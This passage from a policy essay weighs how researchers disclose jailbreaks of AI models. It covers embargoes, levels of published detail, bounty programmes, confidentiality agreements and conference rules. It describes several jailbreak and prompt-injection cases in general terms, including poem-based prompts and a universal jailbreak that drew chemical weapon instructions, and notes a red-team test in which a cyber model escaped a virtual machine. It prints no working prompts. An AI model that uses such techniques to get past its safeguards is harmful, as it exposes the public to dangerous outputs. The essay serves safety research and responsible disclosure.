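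These are important benefits, but they don't depend on publishing the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves propose regular statistics for each model on how many jailbreaks people found, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. A buyer could use these figures to compare two models without seeing any prompts. A regulator might need to see the method to check a developer's claims, but it can receive the details privately.

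Other developers are a harder case because a jailbreak that works on one model may well work on theirs, and they need more detailed information than statistics to fix the flaw. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. A small developer outside the forum may hear nothing. That risk is one of the better arguments for publishing a method eventually, though small developers would still be safer if they heard about it before attackers did.

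Publicity can also push a slow developer to act. Software customers have a reason to complain about a flaw in a product they depend on, but the people harmed by a jailbreak may not be customers, and some customers would prefer a model that refuses less. Developers may therefore feel even less commercial pressure to fix jailbreaks than software companies felt to fix flaws, which makes outside pressure more valuable.

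That pressure can come from sources other than a public prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has a much more open reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks than for those involving biological or chemical weapons, and they attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. Their interpretation suggests that a government's reaction can change a developer's behaviour even if the public never sees the method.

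If a developer ignores a researcher who reports a jailbreak, the researcher could show the jailbreak to an independent expert and then announce publicly that it exists, that the expert has confirmed it and that the developer hasn't fixed it. Even this announcement creates the attention hazard described earlier, and some developers may ignore it. Publishing the prompt would increase the pressure, but it would also give attackers the jailbreak while the only organisation able to fix it was still refusing to. With installed software, administrators could at least use the published details to protect themselves until the developer released a fix.

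### Embargoes when AI can find the same flaw

An embargo makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before the patch is ready. AI tools that search code for flaws make it more likely that they will.

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote to oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that his projects were receiving a flood of reports from people who had used language models to find flaws. He was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. He also worried that AI services might train on what maintainers typed into them about a secret flaw and later reveal it to other users.

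Greg Dahlman (2026), replying under the heading *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, thought the training risk was fairly small in this case because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. On rediscovery, he wanted to know whether the flaw had been easy to find, perhaps with a free model on a small desktop computer, or whether Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars on the search.

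Suppose 100 attackers would use a certain flaw if they knew about it, the patch will be ready in 14 days, and each attacker has a fixed chance per day of finding the flaw on their own. An "attacker-day" is one day on which one attacker knows about the flaw.

| Chance of finding it per day | Attacker-days if published now | Attacker-days under embargo | Reduction from the embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
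| 2% | 1,400 | 193 | 86% |
| 30% | 1,400 | 1,168 | 17% |

The embargo prevents most of the exposure if the flaw is hard to find, but achieves little if it is very easy to find. In that case, it may be better to tell users immediately so they can switch off the affected feature. Stanley's proposal is reasonable for flaws like those in the second row, but applying it to all flaws found with AI would be a mistake, because some will be like those in the first.

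Real attacks also suggest that an embargo can help when a few attackers already know about the flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, based on data from 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. But attackers had already been using the flaws for an average of 312 days, protected by secrecy. These results fit a short embargo better than either immediate publication or indefinite silence.

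Dahlman also objected that somebody still has to write the patches. AI has made flaws easier to find, but he didn't think it had made them equally easy to repair. He noted that on simple tests of writing code that is both correct and secure, models succeeded only slightly more than half the time. Ending embargoes would give maintainers more emergencies but no more time, and he expected the constant interruptions to slow them down. This argument is convincing for projects run by volunteers, but a large company with plenty of engineers might be able to respond to public pressure by assigning more of them to write patches.

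AI can also help attackers after the embargo ends. Vendors sometimes release a patch but withhold the details so that customers have time to install it. If a model can compare the old and new versions of a program and write an exploit for the flaw that was fixed, the patch reveals much of what the vendor withheld. The honeypot study found signs of this more than twenty years ago, when people had to do the work by hand. As models get better at writing exploits, withholding details will protect customers for less time.

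That time was already short. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* reports an analysis by Charrier and Weiner of 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited by attackers. Attackers used 97 of them as zero-days, and the average time to exploit was five days. The analysis covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't show that attackers exploit a typical flaw within a week. It also predates the AI tools that worried Stanley, so it doesn't measure how much those tools have shortened the time. But five days is very little time for an organisation that tests every patch before installing it, and faster exploit writing would leave even less.

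Hosted AI models largely avoid this last problem. When a developer repairs a classifier on its own servers, attackers don't get the old and new versions to compare, and users don't have to install anything. Anyone who already had the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working, but others learn almost nothing from the repair. An embargo on a jailbreak can therefore remain useful even as embargoes on software flaws become less useful, unless the model is so weakly protected that an automated search would soon find the same jailbreak.

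## How much detail researchers need to publish

A researcher who makes a jailbreak public also has to decide how much detail to publish. She could publish anything from a one-line announcement to a program that writes new jailbreaks on demand. The table lists six levels of detail and what each adds for four kinds of reader.

| What she publishes | Developer | Scientist repeating the study | Policymaker | Novice attacker |
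|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A reason to look for it | Almost nothing | A warning, but no way to judge it | A reason to start searching |
| Which models and harms it affects | Where to look first | Which models to test | How serious it is and which companies to question | Which model to try |
| The general kind of weakness | Enough to search for examples | Enough to test the idea with her own prompts | Whether other companies probably share it | Usually little, but a lot if the idea is easy to apply |
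| A full description | Enough to rebuild the attack | Enough to repeat the experiment with some work | Little more | Little, unless he has help |
| Working prompts | Examples to test and train on at once | A way to check the reported success rate | Little more | A jailbreak he can copy |
| An automated tool | Many variations, and a test to rerun after each fix | The same test for every new model | Scores to compare, if somebody runs it | New prompts after the developer blocks the old ones |

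Policymakers get nearly everything they can use from the first three levels. Developers benefit from all six, but the researcher can send them the details privately. Scientists may also need the prompts or code, but sharing these privately is harder because she doesn't know in advance who those scientists will be. The case for publishing full details therefore rests mostly on scientists' needs.

The levels are also less separate than the table suggests, because software can turn a description into a working attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that converts published jailbreak papers into runnable programs so that researchers can compare the attacks under the same conditions. Its impact statement acknowledges that reducing the work needed to reproduce attacks may also make misuse easier.

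In the earlier example with four audiences, the paper without prompts did slightly more good than harm with a 30-day fix, because only 5% of the attackers who lacked the method could rebuild it. Above about 7%, the paper would do more harm than good. Leaving out the prompts will protect people less as AI gets better at reconstructing them.

Many researchers don't explain how they decided how much detail to publish. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves. Of these, 21 released their source code and another 6 printed the attack prompts. Only 4 said they had withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, and 23 didn't say whether their code was available.

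### The argument from reproducibility

The scientific case for publishing everything has four premises:

1. Other scientists should be able to check a claim about a jailbreak before anyone relies on it.
2. They need the prompts or code to check it.
3. Nobody knows in advance who will want to check, so the details must be public.
4. The benefits of this checking outweigh the harm that attackers do with the details.

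*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that careless evaluation has often held back research on attacks against machine learning, even for simple problems, and that language models have made this worse. A jailbreak's success rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed and who judged the answers. A team that tried a thousand prompts and reported only the best twenty could make a weak attack look strong.

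The second premise is only partly true. A scientist needs the original prompts to confirm an exact success rate, but she can check whether the weakness is real by writing her own prompts from a general description. This may be the better test because it doesn't depend on which prompts the first team selected. Even the original prompts may not be enough for an exact replication. Developers change their models and block jailbreaks, so a prompt that fails today may have worked a year ago. Repeating the experiment would then require the old model, which often only the developer can provide.

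Checking a result and building on it are different activities, but the third premise conflates them. One or two competent outsiders can check a success rate, and a researcher can find them without making the details public. New ideas, however, may come from somebody she has never heard of. Restricting the details therefore does hinder future research, but it doesn't make the existing result less trustworthy.

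Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what output the jailbreak makes available. A modest scientific benefit may justify publication if other models freely provide the same output, but hardly any benefit would justify it if the output helps with a pathogen. Timing also matters, because a study usually loses little if its confirmation comes a few months later, after the developer has fixed the flaw.

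I think the argument shows that someone independent should be able to see the prompts, and that researchers should usually publish them once they no longer work. That argument is a poor reason to publish dangerous prompts before then. Prompts may work forever on an open-weight model, so the decision to publish them has to depend on how much harm they enable.

### Papers that no longer teach anything

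Some jailbreak papers may have too little scientific value to justify any risk. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay presented at the AI conference ICLR in 2025, Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for higher scores. He complains that researchers now chase slightly higher success rates and learn little about why safeguards fail.

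In his ICLR Blogposts essay, Rando asks researchers whether they expect to find a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one. He sees little academic interest in the second kind of paper, which typically varies a well-known trick and reports a 5% improvement on the same models. He also sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch, because researchers already know that patches don't remove the underlying weakness.

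He wants papers that break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or that study new kinds of system, such as agents and models that handle images as well as text. He also wants researchers to hold new defences to a high standard.

In the essay, Rando responds to three objections from colleagues. The first is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, since everybody thinks their own paper is the exception. He agrees and suggests asking outsiders early in a project, but still thinks reflection helps. The second is that minor papers train people who may later make a breakthrough. He largely accepts this, but would prefer them to train on more promising problems. The third is that models are becoming harder to jailbreak, so the field may be making progress. He attributes most of this to closed commercial systems with many components, and warns that their secrecy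 makes it harder to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem.

He is probably too dismissive of research that defeats patches. Scientists may learn nothing new from it, but the developer and companies that rely on the model need to know that the fix failed. The developer could learn this from a private report, and the companies from a published statistic, without another paper.

His advice would also do little to reduce the danger. The papers he values most, which break the best defences, often contain the details that would help attackers most. Attackers gain much less from a hundredth variation on a familiar trick, although it may revive a jailbreak that a developer had blocked. If the field follows his advice, it will publish fewer papers but face harder decisions about how much detail to include.

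### The case for releasing attack research

Elastic's *Why we release our security research* defends a more open approach. Researchers at Endgame, a security company that later joined Elastic, wrote it a week after OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. They had released a tool that learned to hide malicious programs from antivirus software, along with a dataset and a detection model that attackers could study.

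The researchers argue that defenders can manage weaknesses better if they know about them, and that publishing code exposes anyone who reports only their best results. They also considered that their tool for disguising malware targeted an imitation of commercial antivirus products, and that using it against a real one would have taken a lot of effort when criminals had easier methods. They tried not to release anything that exploited "low hanging fruit", and they published a defence with each attack.

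Their principles for release include warning affected parties early and debating the decision with people who have no stake in publication. They ask critics not to assume that an author who releases something is reckless or greedy. They also accept that some models may be too dangerous to release. They propose an outside review for such models, followed by a report that includes a way to reduce the harm.

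This is a good case for releasing research that takes substantial resources to misuse. It is a much weaker case for publishing working jailbreak prompts, because a prompt targets a real product and is very easy to copy. A prompt that still works is low-hanging fruit by the Endgame researchers' standard.

### Easy to find, or easy to copy

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues released a jailbreak method in full, including the code, after notifying the companies whose models it affected. They argued that the technique was simple to implement, that similar ones had appeared before and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it.

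Icaro Lab, a research group in Italy, made the opposite decision in 2025. Farrant (2025) reported that prompts the lab had written as poems got unsafe answers in 62% of tests across 25 leading models. The lab withheld these poems because people could easily replicate them, and included only a harmless version in its paper. According to a WIRED report copied by the AI Incident Database, the researchers considered the poems too dangerous to share and said the technique was "probably easier than one might think".

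One team published and the other did not, yet both gave the method's simplicity as a reason. Skilled attackers would probably find a simple method anyway, so they learn little from its publication, but novices can use it as soon as they hear of it. Zou and colleagues' argument about a dedicated team covers skilled attackers but not novices.

Releasing the code had a lasting scientific benefit. According to Rando's essay, researchers still use the original method to test how robust models are, rather than its slightly improved successors. They could hardly have adopted it as a shared test from a summary without code. Models in 2023 were also much less capable, so jailbreaking them gave users fewer dangerous capabilities. Releasing code for a universal jailbreak of a leading model in 2026 would be harder to defend.

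Icaro Lab probably achieved less by withholding its tested prompts than it seems to have intended. This stopped people from copying the prompts, but news coverage revealed the general idea, which was the easy part to use. The idea wasn't entirely new either, since LessWrong's *Jailbreaking (AIs)*, a list of forum posts, includes one from October 2024 whose title suggests the same approach. If the researchers were right that the method is easy, other people can test whether it works by writing their own poems. But they can't confirm the 62% figure without the original prompts, and no independent replication of the full study seems to be public.

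*ADVERSA* (2026) takes a third approach, describing the general strategies behind several jailbreaks but leaving out the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. The author didn't notify the developers before publication because the strategies were already widely known. This reasoning is a little inconsistent, because if the exact prompts would help attackers enough to justify withholding them, the developers could have used them to improve their safeguards.

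*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more careful approach, in which the makers of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, gave their jailbreaks and results to leading AI companies before publishing them.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

Virologists once tried to publish a dangerous result while giving the full details only to some readers. In 2011, two teams submitted papers on how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, sent his to *Nature*. That October, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel, to review both.

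The board thought the work had great potential for misuse. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to a National Academies timeline, the US health department agreed and passed the recommendation on as non-binding advice. The government also began working on a secure way to give the details to people "with a legitimate need", because flu researchers and laboratories tracking the virus around the world could use them.

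The virologist Vincent Racaniello objected to such a restriction. In comments published by the science writer Carl Zimmer, he argued that little-known scientists often do the best experiments because they see a problem afresh. A list of approved readers would leave them out. Racaniello also thought that Fouchier's finding enabled only further experiments.

*Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut the papers if the government found a way to distribute the full versions. But experts who met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 concluded that this was impractical, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. They recommended publishing both papers in full.

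The law was another obstacle to limiting the audience. CTV News reported that withholding the details on security grounds would have triggered export controls, which would have made it impossible to share the details at all. Even the people the board wanted to include could then have been excluded.

At the end of March the board met again to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision.

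People gave different reasons for the reversal. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health, since his team had explained how close circulating viruses were to spreading this way. One board member told reporters that the board would have preferred to keep the details out. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reported that the board still wanted Fouchier to clarify parts of his paper and leave out some information he had given the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

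The board wanted to share the details with only a chosen audience, but it had no way to do that, so it had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody. The government had about two months between the board's recommendation and the WHO meeting to create a secure channel. It would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, send them the details legally and trust all of them to keep them secret. Anyone who wants restricted publication for AI research should therefore set up the channel before anyone produces a dangerous result.

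The comparison is otherwise a poor guide to jailbreaks of hosted models. No company could repair H5N1, so many laboratories needed the details of the flu experiments to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Only the developer needs the details of a jailbreak to repair a hosted model. A jailbreak may also stop working, while the flu details stayed useful to an attacker. But a novice can copy a prompt in seconds, and repeating the flu experiments took a laboratory and great skill.

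The 2012 failure is therefore weak evidence that restricted sharing can't work for jailbreaks. It is more relevant to open-weight models, because everyone who runs a copy would need the details to protect it.

### Sharing details without publishing them

AI and security researchers already have several ways to let others check their work without publishing everything. The simplest is to give prompts to people who ask, as *ADVERSA* offers to do. But a single author has to judge strangers' intentions, may favour people she knows and may stop answering emails after changing jobs.

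A restricted repository solves the last problem. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX, an association for computer systems research, recommended that authors store sensitive material on a permanent platform where they control access. Authors still had to publish everything else, so a team couldn't use one dangerous file as an excuse to hide all its data. But authors still decide whose requests to approve, and they may not want to help a rival who doubts their results.

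Independent checking avoids this conflict of interest. The same conference had a committee that could test whether a paper's code worked and reproduced its results, even if the authors couldn't make the code public. At least two members reviewed each submission, under instructions to keep the material confidential and not retain any. USENIX allowed submissions to include "exploits under embargo".

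This nearly satisfies the reproducibility argument. Readers learn that somebody outside the team got the same result, and attackers get no prompts. But the test was optional, and a badge doesn't let other scientists examine the method or improve on it. For jailbreaks, the committee would also need access to the model version the authors tested. If the outputs concerned pathogens, it would need members who could judge whether the answers were dangerous, and those members would be handling dangerous material themselves.

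Delayed release keeps the details from attackers for a while and gives them to scientists later. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) allowed researchers to withhold an attack method if attackers might use it before defences were in place. This is a better reason than a vague claim that the material is dangerous, because it no longer applies once the defences exist.

For the 2027 conference, USENIX will also let authors keep an accepted paper secret until the first day of the event. A paper from the first round of submissions could stay secret for about seven months after its final version is due. This period ends when the conference starts, though a developer may need more or less time.

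### What conferences require

Conferences can influence these choices because researchers want their papers accepted. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers over ethics, but only USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required every paper to have an ethics section. Only USENIX required every paper to discuss how the authors had reduced possible harm. Four of the six asked for coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities where it applied.

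The 2026 USENIX rules were unusually demanding. Authors had to consider everyone the research or its publication might affect and explain why they decided to go ahead. They were expected to report vulnerabilities as soon as they found them, and the conference could reject a paper if they submitted it before reporting and had no convincing reason for the delay. USENIX also told authors in its guidelines that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

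Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that USENIX Security 2025 rejected more than 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because they lacked the newly required ethics section. Several of the 20 people they interviewed in the field warned that too many rules could encourage empty compliance, such as having a language model write the section.

For 2027, USENIX made the ethics section optional, though it strongly encourages one and reviewers will still assess ethics. The section on sharing code and data remains compulsory. Authors must therefore explain in writing why they are withholding code or data, but need not explain why they are releasing it unless somebody asks. For papers that contain working attacks, the decision to release is the one that should require an explanation.

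AI venues leave more to reviewers. At NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, ethics specialists mainly examine papers that the ordinary reviewers have flagged, and the main programme committee alone decides whether to accept them. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers who release a model with a high risk of misuse should include safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct, though such an agreement will not stop a dishonest user. TMLR, a machine-learning journal, expects authors who present a new attack to include defences or other ways of limiting the harm.

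Requiring a discussion of ethics may not change what researchers release. In Happe and Cito's sample, 57% of the papers mentioned that attackers could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse, such as restricting access or giving defenders specific advice. Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to acknowledge the danger than papers that didn't (70% vs. 44%). Most of the sample predates the 2026 rules, so it can't show whether those rules helped. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap between acknowledging misuse and acting against it, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the possible harm.

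In nine of the 54 papers, researchers deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of the nine papers mentions telling the developer. Some of the researchers may have done so without reporting it. Conferences already expect researchers to report software flaws, and Happe and Cito want the same expectation for safeguard bypasses. A conference could ask authors whether they told the developer and why they published as much detail as they did. Authors could answer both questions in a few sentences, and reviewers could check the first answer by asking for the developer's reply.

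## Reporting a jailbreak privately: channels, deadlines and legal protection

Researchers can report a jailbreak privately before publishing it only if the developer has a channel for reports and staff to answer them. Software companies set up such arrangements over several decades, often under pressure from researchers. AI companies have copied parts of this system, but several exclude jailbreaks from it.

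### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. She sends the vendor a private report with the steps that reproduce it, and the vendor acknowledges the report. Engineers then triage it, which means confirming the flaw, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to work on it. While they write a fix, she keeps the flaw secret under an embargo. Once the fix is out or the agreed deadline has passed, she or the vendor publishes an advisory to explain the flaw and tell users what to install.

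A researcher can turn to CERT/CC if the vendor ignores her or if the flaw affects many vendors. CERT/CC, which has accepted reports of security flaws since 1988, contacts the vendors, arranges a common embargo and publishes an advisory when the embargo ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave value this arrangement because no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely.

Fixed deadlines have the same purpose. CERT/CC usually publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team normally holds back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install it. In 2025 the team also began announcing new reports within about a week, naming the product and the deadline but not describing the flaw.

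Each step relies on assumptions that may not hold for a jailbreak.

| Step | What it assumes | Why a jailbreak may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The vendor has a contact for this kind of problem | Many developers' security contacts exclude jailbreaks |
| Acknowledgement | The finder learns that a person has the report | She may get only an automated reply, or none |
| Triage | Engineers can reproduce the flaw and see what it does | The model may answer differently each time, and judging an answer about a pathogen takes a specialist |
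| Fix | The vendor can remove the fault | A new safeguard may block the reported prompt but miss its variations |
| Embargo | Everyone who needs to make a fix knows about the flaw | The same jailbreak may work on models whose developers know nothing of it |
| Publication | Users can protect themselves once they know | Users of a hosted model have nothing to install |

Triage often goes wrong because reports leave out basic facts. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the exact model and version, and whether the finder used the website, the API or another company's product. Most of the systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

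Someone who finds a jailbreak can also do less to help fix it. In the oss-security mailing-list discussion, Lucas Holt asked people who publish flaws found with AI to include at least a possible patch, and Jeremy Stanley agreed. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model can't write a patch, because she has no access to the model's classifiers or training. She can only supply examples and check whether they still work after the fix.

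Disclosure deadlines carry over especially badly from software to jailbreaks. A software deadline works because the vendor believes the researcher will publish, and because users can then respond to the flaw. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with a pathogen, no responsible finder will publish it after 90 days, and the developer knows this. A threat to announce only that the jailbreak exists and remains unfixed would be more believable, and Project Zero's early announcements are a useful model.

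Some AI companies have missed software-style deadlines too. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews flaws that a security researcher found in AI coding tools and similar products. Most involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. In an "alarming number" of cases, the vendor had not fixed the flaw after 90 or 120 days, and the researcher published it. Publishing these flaws was easier to justify than publishing a jailbreak would be, because people who learn that a coding tool is vulnerable can stop using it or limit what it may do.

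### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

In August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic was about to test one by invitation only. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both find jailbreaks themselves, so they know the channels firsthand but also have an interest in better terms for finders.

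| Channel | Who can use it | Reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nothing that the confidentiality agreement covers |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak | That the programme exists and that she takes part |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once she has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
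| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | No specific rule for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI's email address for model issues | Anyone | None mentioned | No specific rule for jailbreaks |
| Google's feedback tools | Anyone who uses the product | None | No specific rule for jailbreaks |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own pages give a narrower scope. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) covers universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer a set of harmful questions about biological threats. OpenAI also limits its bounty to biology. Someone who finds a way to get a model's help with a chemical weapon may therefore not qualify for either reward, even if the finding is just as serious.

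The essay also calls for bounties that run all year instead of for a month or two. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI had already made this change. In March 2026, Anthropic described its programme as ongoing. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that its bounty for GPT-5.5 would become a permanent programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The original terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required one prompt that made the model answer all five test questions in a new conversation. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion.

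Anthropic is a partial exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere to safely disclose a jailbreak of this kind to a developer. Its general bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks, but in the May 2026 rules Anthropic gives an email address for them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of software flaws within three business days, but it isn't clear whether this covers jailbreaks sent to either address.

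Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. The company launched it on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne when the model returned from its suspension. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants don't sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. But the programme covers only one model and one kind of harm, so someone who finds a biological jailbreak of Fable 5 still has to choose between the private bounty and reporting by email.

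The other large developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Longpre and colleagues partly confirm this for Google, which accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a legal form, but they could not explain a jailbreak method and were not promised a response.

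SpaceXAI directs people to report model issues by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI may have read his email and repaired the model without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell a quiet repair from neglect, so she doesn't know whether publishing is safe. An acknowledgement would take the developer very little effort and remove at least some of that uncertainty.

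Organisations with good contacts don't always do much better. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to the organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act.

Fear of lawsuits may partly explain why some reports go unanswered. Legal scholars have warned that when a company records a danger, a victim could later use that record to show negligence. Ignoring an email leaves less evidence than sending a detailed reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI took liability seriously, but not that any developer ignored a report because of it. A law that made it worse for a company to ignore a credible report than to have a record of one would remove any such incentive.

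### What confidentiality agreements protect and hide

Both biology bounties require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This is reasonable because a working universal jailbreak would be dangerous in public until the developer fixed it, and some of the answers it produced would stay dangerous afterwards. Anthropic also gives participants its test questions. If these leaked, the company would have to replace them, since people could tailor an attack to those questions that worked poorly on any others.

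These reasons justify secrecy about prompts, answers and test questions, but the agreements cover far more. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so a participant can't even describe how the company handled her report. Anthropic requires its consent before anyone discloses a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Participants also agree that Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever they submit, so it could publish a finding that the researcher must still keep secret.

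Anthropic treats people who find ordinary software flaws differently. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Biological jailbreaks are more dangerous than most software flaws, which is a reason to keep the prompts secret for longer but a weak reason to hide how many jailbreaks people found or how long each repair took.

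Keeping a finished repair secret can also leave other people exposed. The September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a weekly briefing on disclosure policy, describes how the security company Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, an isolated environment inside a computer. In one of its three escapes, the model combined a known flaw with another that programmers had fixed but nobody had entered in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so anyone who relied on the catalogue had no warning about the second flaw. When a developer fixes a jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement, other developers may likewise not know to check their own models.

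Katie Moussouris, who helped Microsoft drop the term "responsible disclosure", has asked why anyone would sign such a contract to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, possibly without pay. Some people will sign for $50,000 or for the free test version of the model that Anthropic provides. Anyone who refuses keeps the right to publish. The agreement therefore mostly restricts people who were already willing to cooperate, while a reckless finder can stay outside the programme.

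It is less clear whether these contracts drive people to publish or sell their jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers post on X instead of agreeing to stay silent indefinitely. Their evidence includes comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's bounty, most of them critical. One user said the work was well within his interests but that signing was a lot to ask. Such comments come from people who felt strongly enough to write, and nobody seems to have counted how many qualified people stay away.

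Lack of awareness is another explanation for many of the public posts. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers didn't know about the existing channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Better contracts wouldn't help someone who has never heard of the programme. Developers could find out which problem is larger by asking people who post jailbreaks publicly whether they knew of a private channel and, if so, why they didn't use it.

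Higher rewards and wider eligibility would probably do more to prevent researchers from selling jailbreaks than looser confidentiality terms would. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market. A confidentiality requirement is unlikely to deter such a person from taking a bounty instead, since they would have to keep the sale quiet too.

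Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let the finder describe her work in general terms after a fix or a set period. She could also inform governments and other affected developers immediately. This would preserve nearly all of the protection the public needs. The main exception is a method so simple that a general description gives it away, as happened with Icaro Lab's poems. For those methods, the finder could publish the date of her report, the kind of harm and the time to repair, and withhold even the general idea until the method no longer worked.

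### When one jailbreak affects several developers

In June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, found a simple way to make ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images. OpenAI said it had added safeguards. About four weeks later, the Axios article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same jailbreak worked on SpaceXAI's Grok. OpenAI's fix had protected only its own model, and the news about ChatGPT had given other people a reason to try the jailbreak on competing models.

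Someone who finds a jailbreak that affects several companies has to contact each one herself. Anthropic asks for this in its disclosure policy. Longpre and colleagues found that the existing reporting forms require from 4 to about 20 answers, use different categories and cover different problems. Someone who reports to five companies may therefore have to write five different reports. She may also have signed a contract with one of them that doesn't clearly allow her to tell the others.

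Anthropic's bounty terms let the company share what participants submit, so it could pass on a jailbreak that affects its competitors even if the finder could not. The company decides whether to do so, and the finder has no way to check.

A shared embargo can also be held up by its slowest member. Suppose six developers are affected and each has an 80% chance of finishing a repair within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all six finish in time is 26% (0.8⁶). The finder would usually have to either miss the deadline or publish the method while at least one model is still unprotected. The finder needs somebody who can press the slow developers and decide what is safe to publish about the rest.

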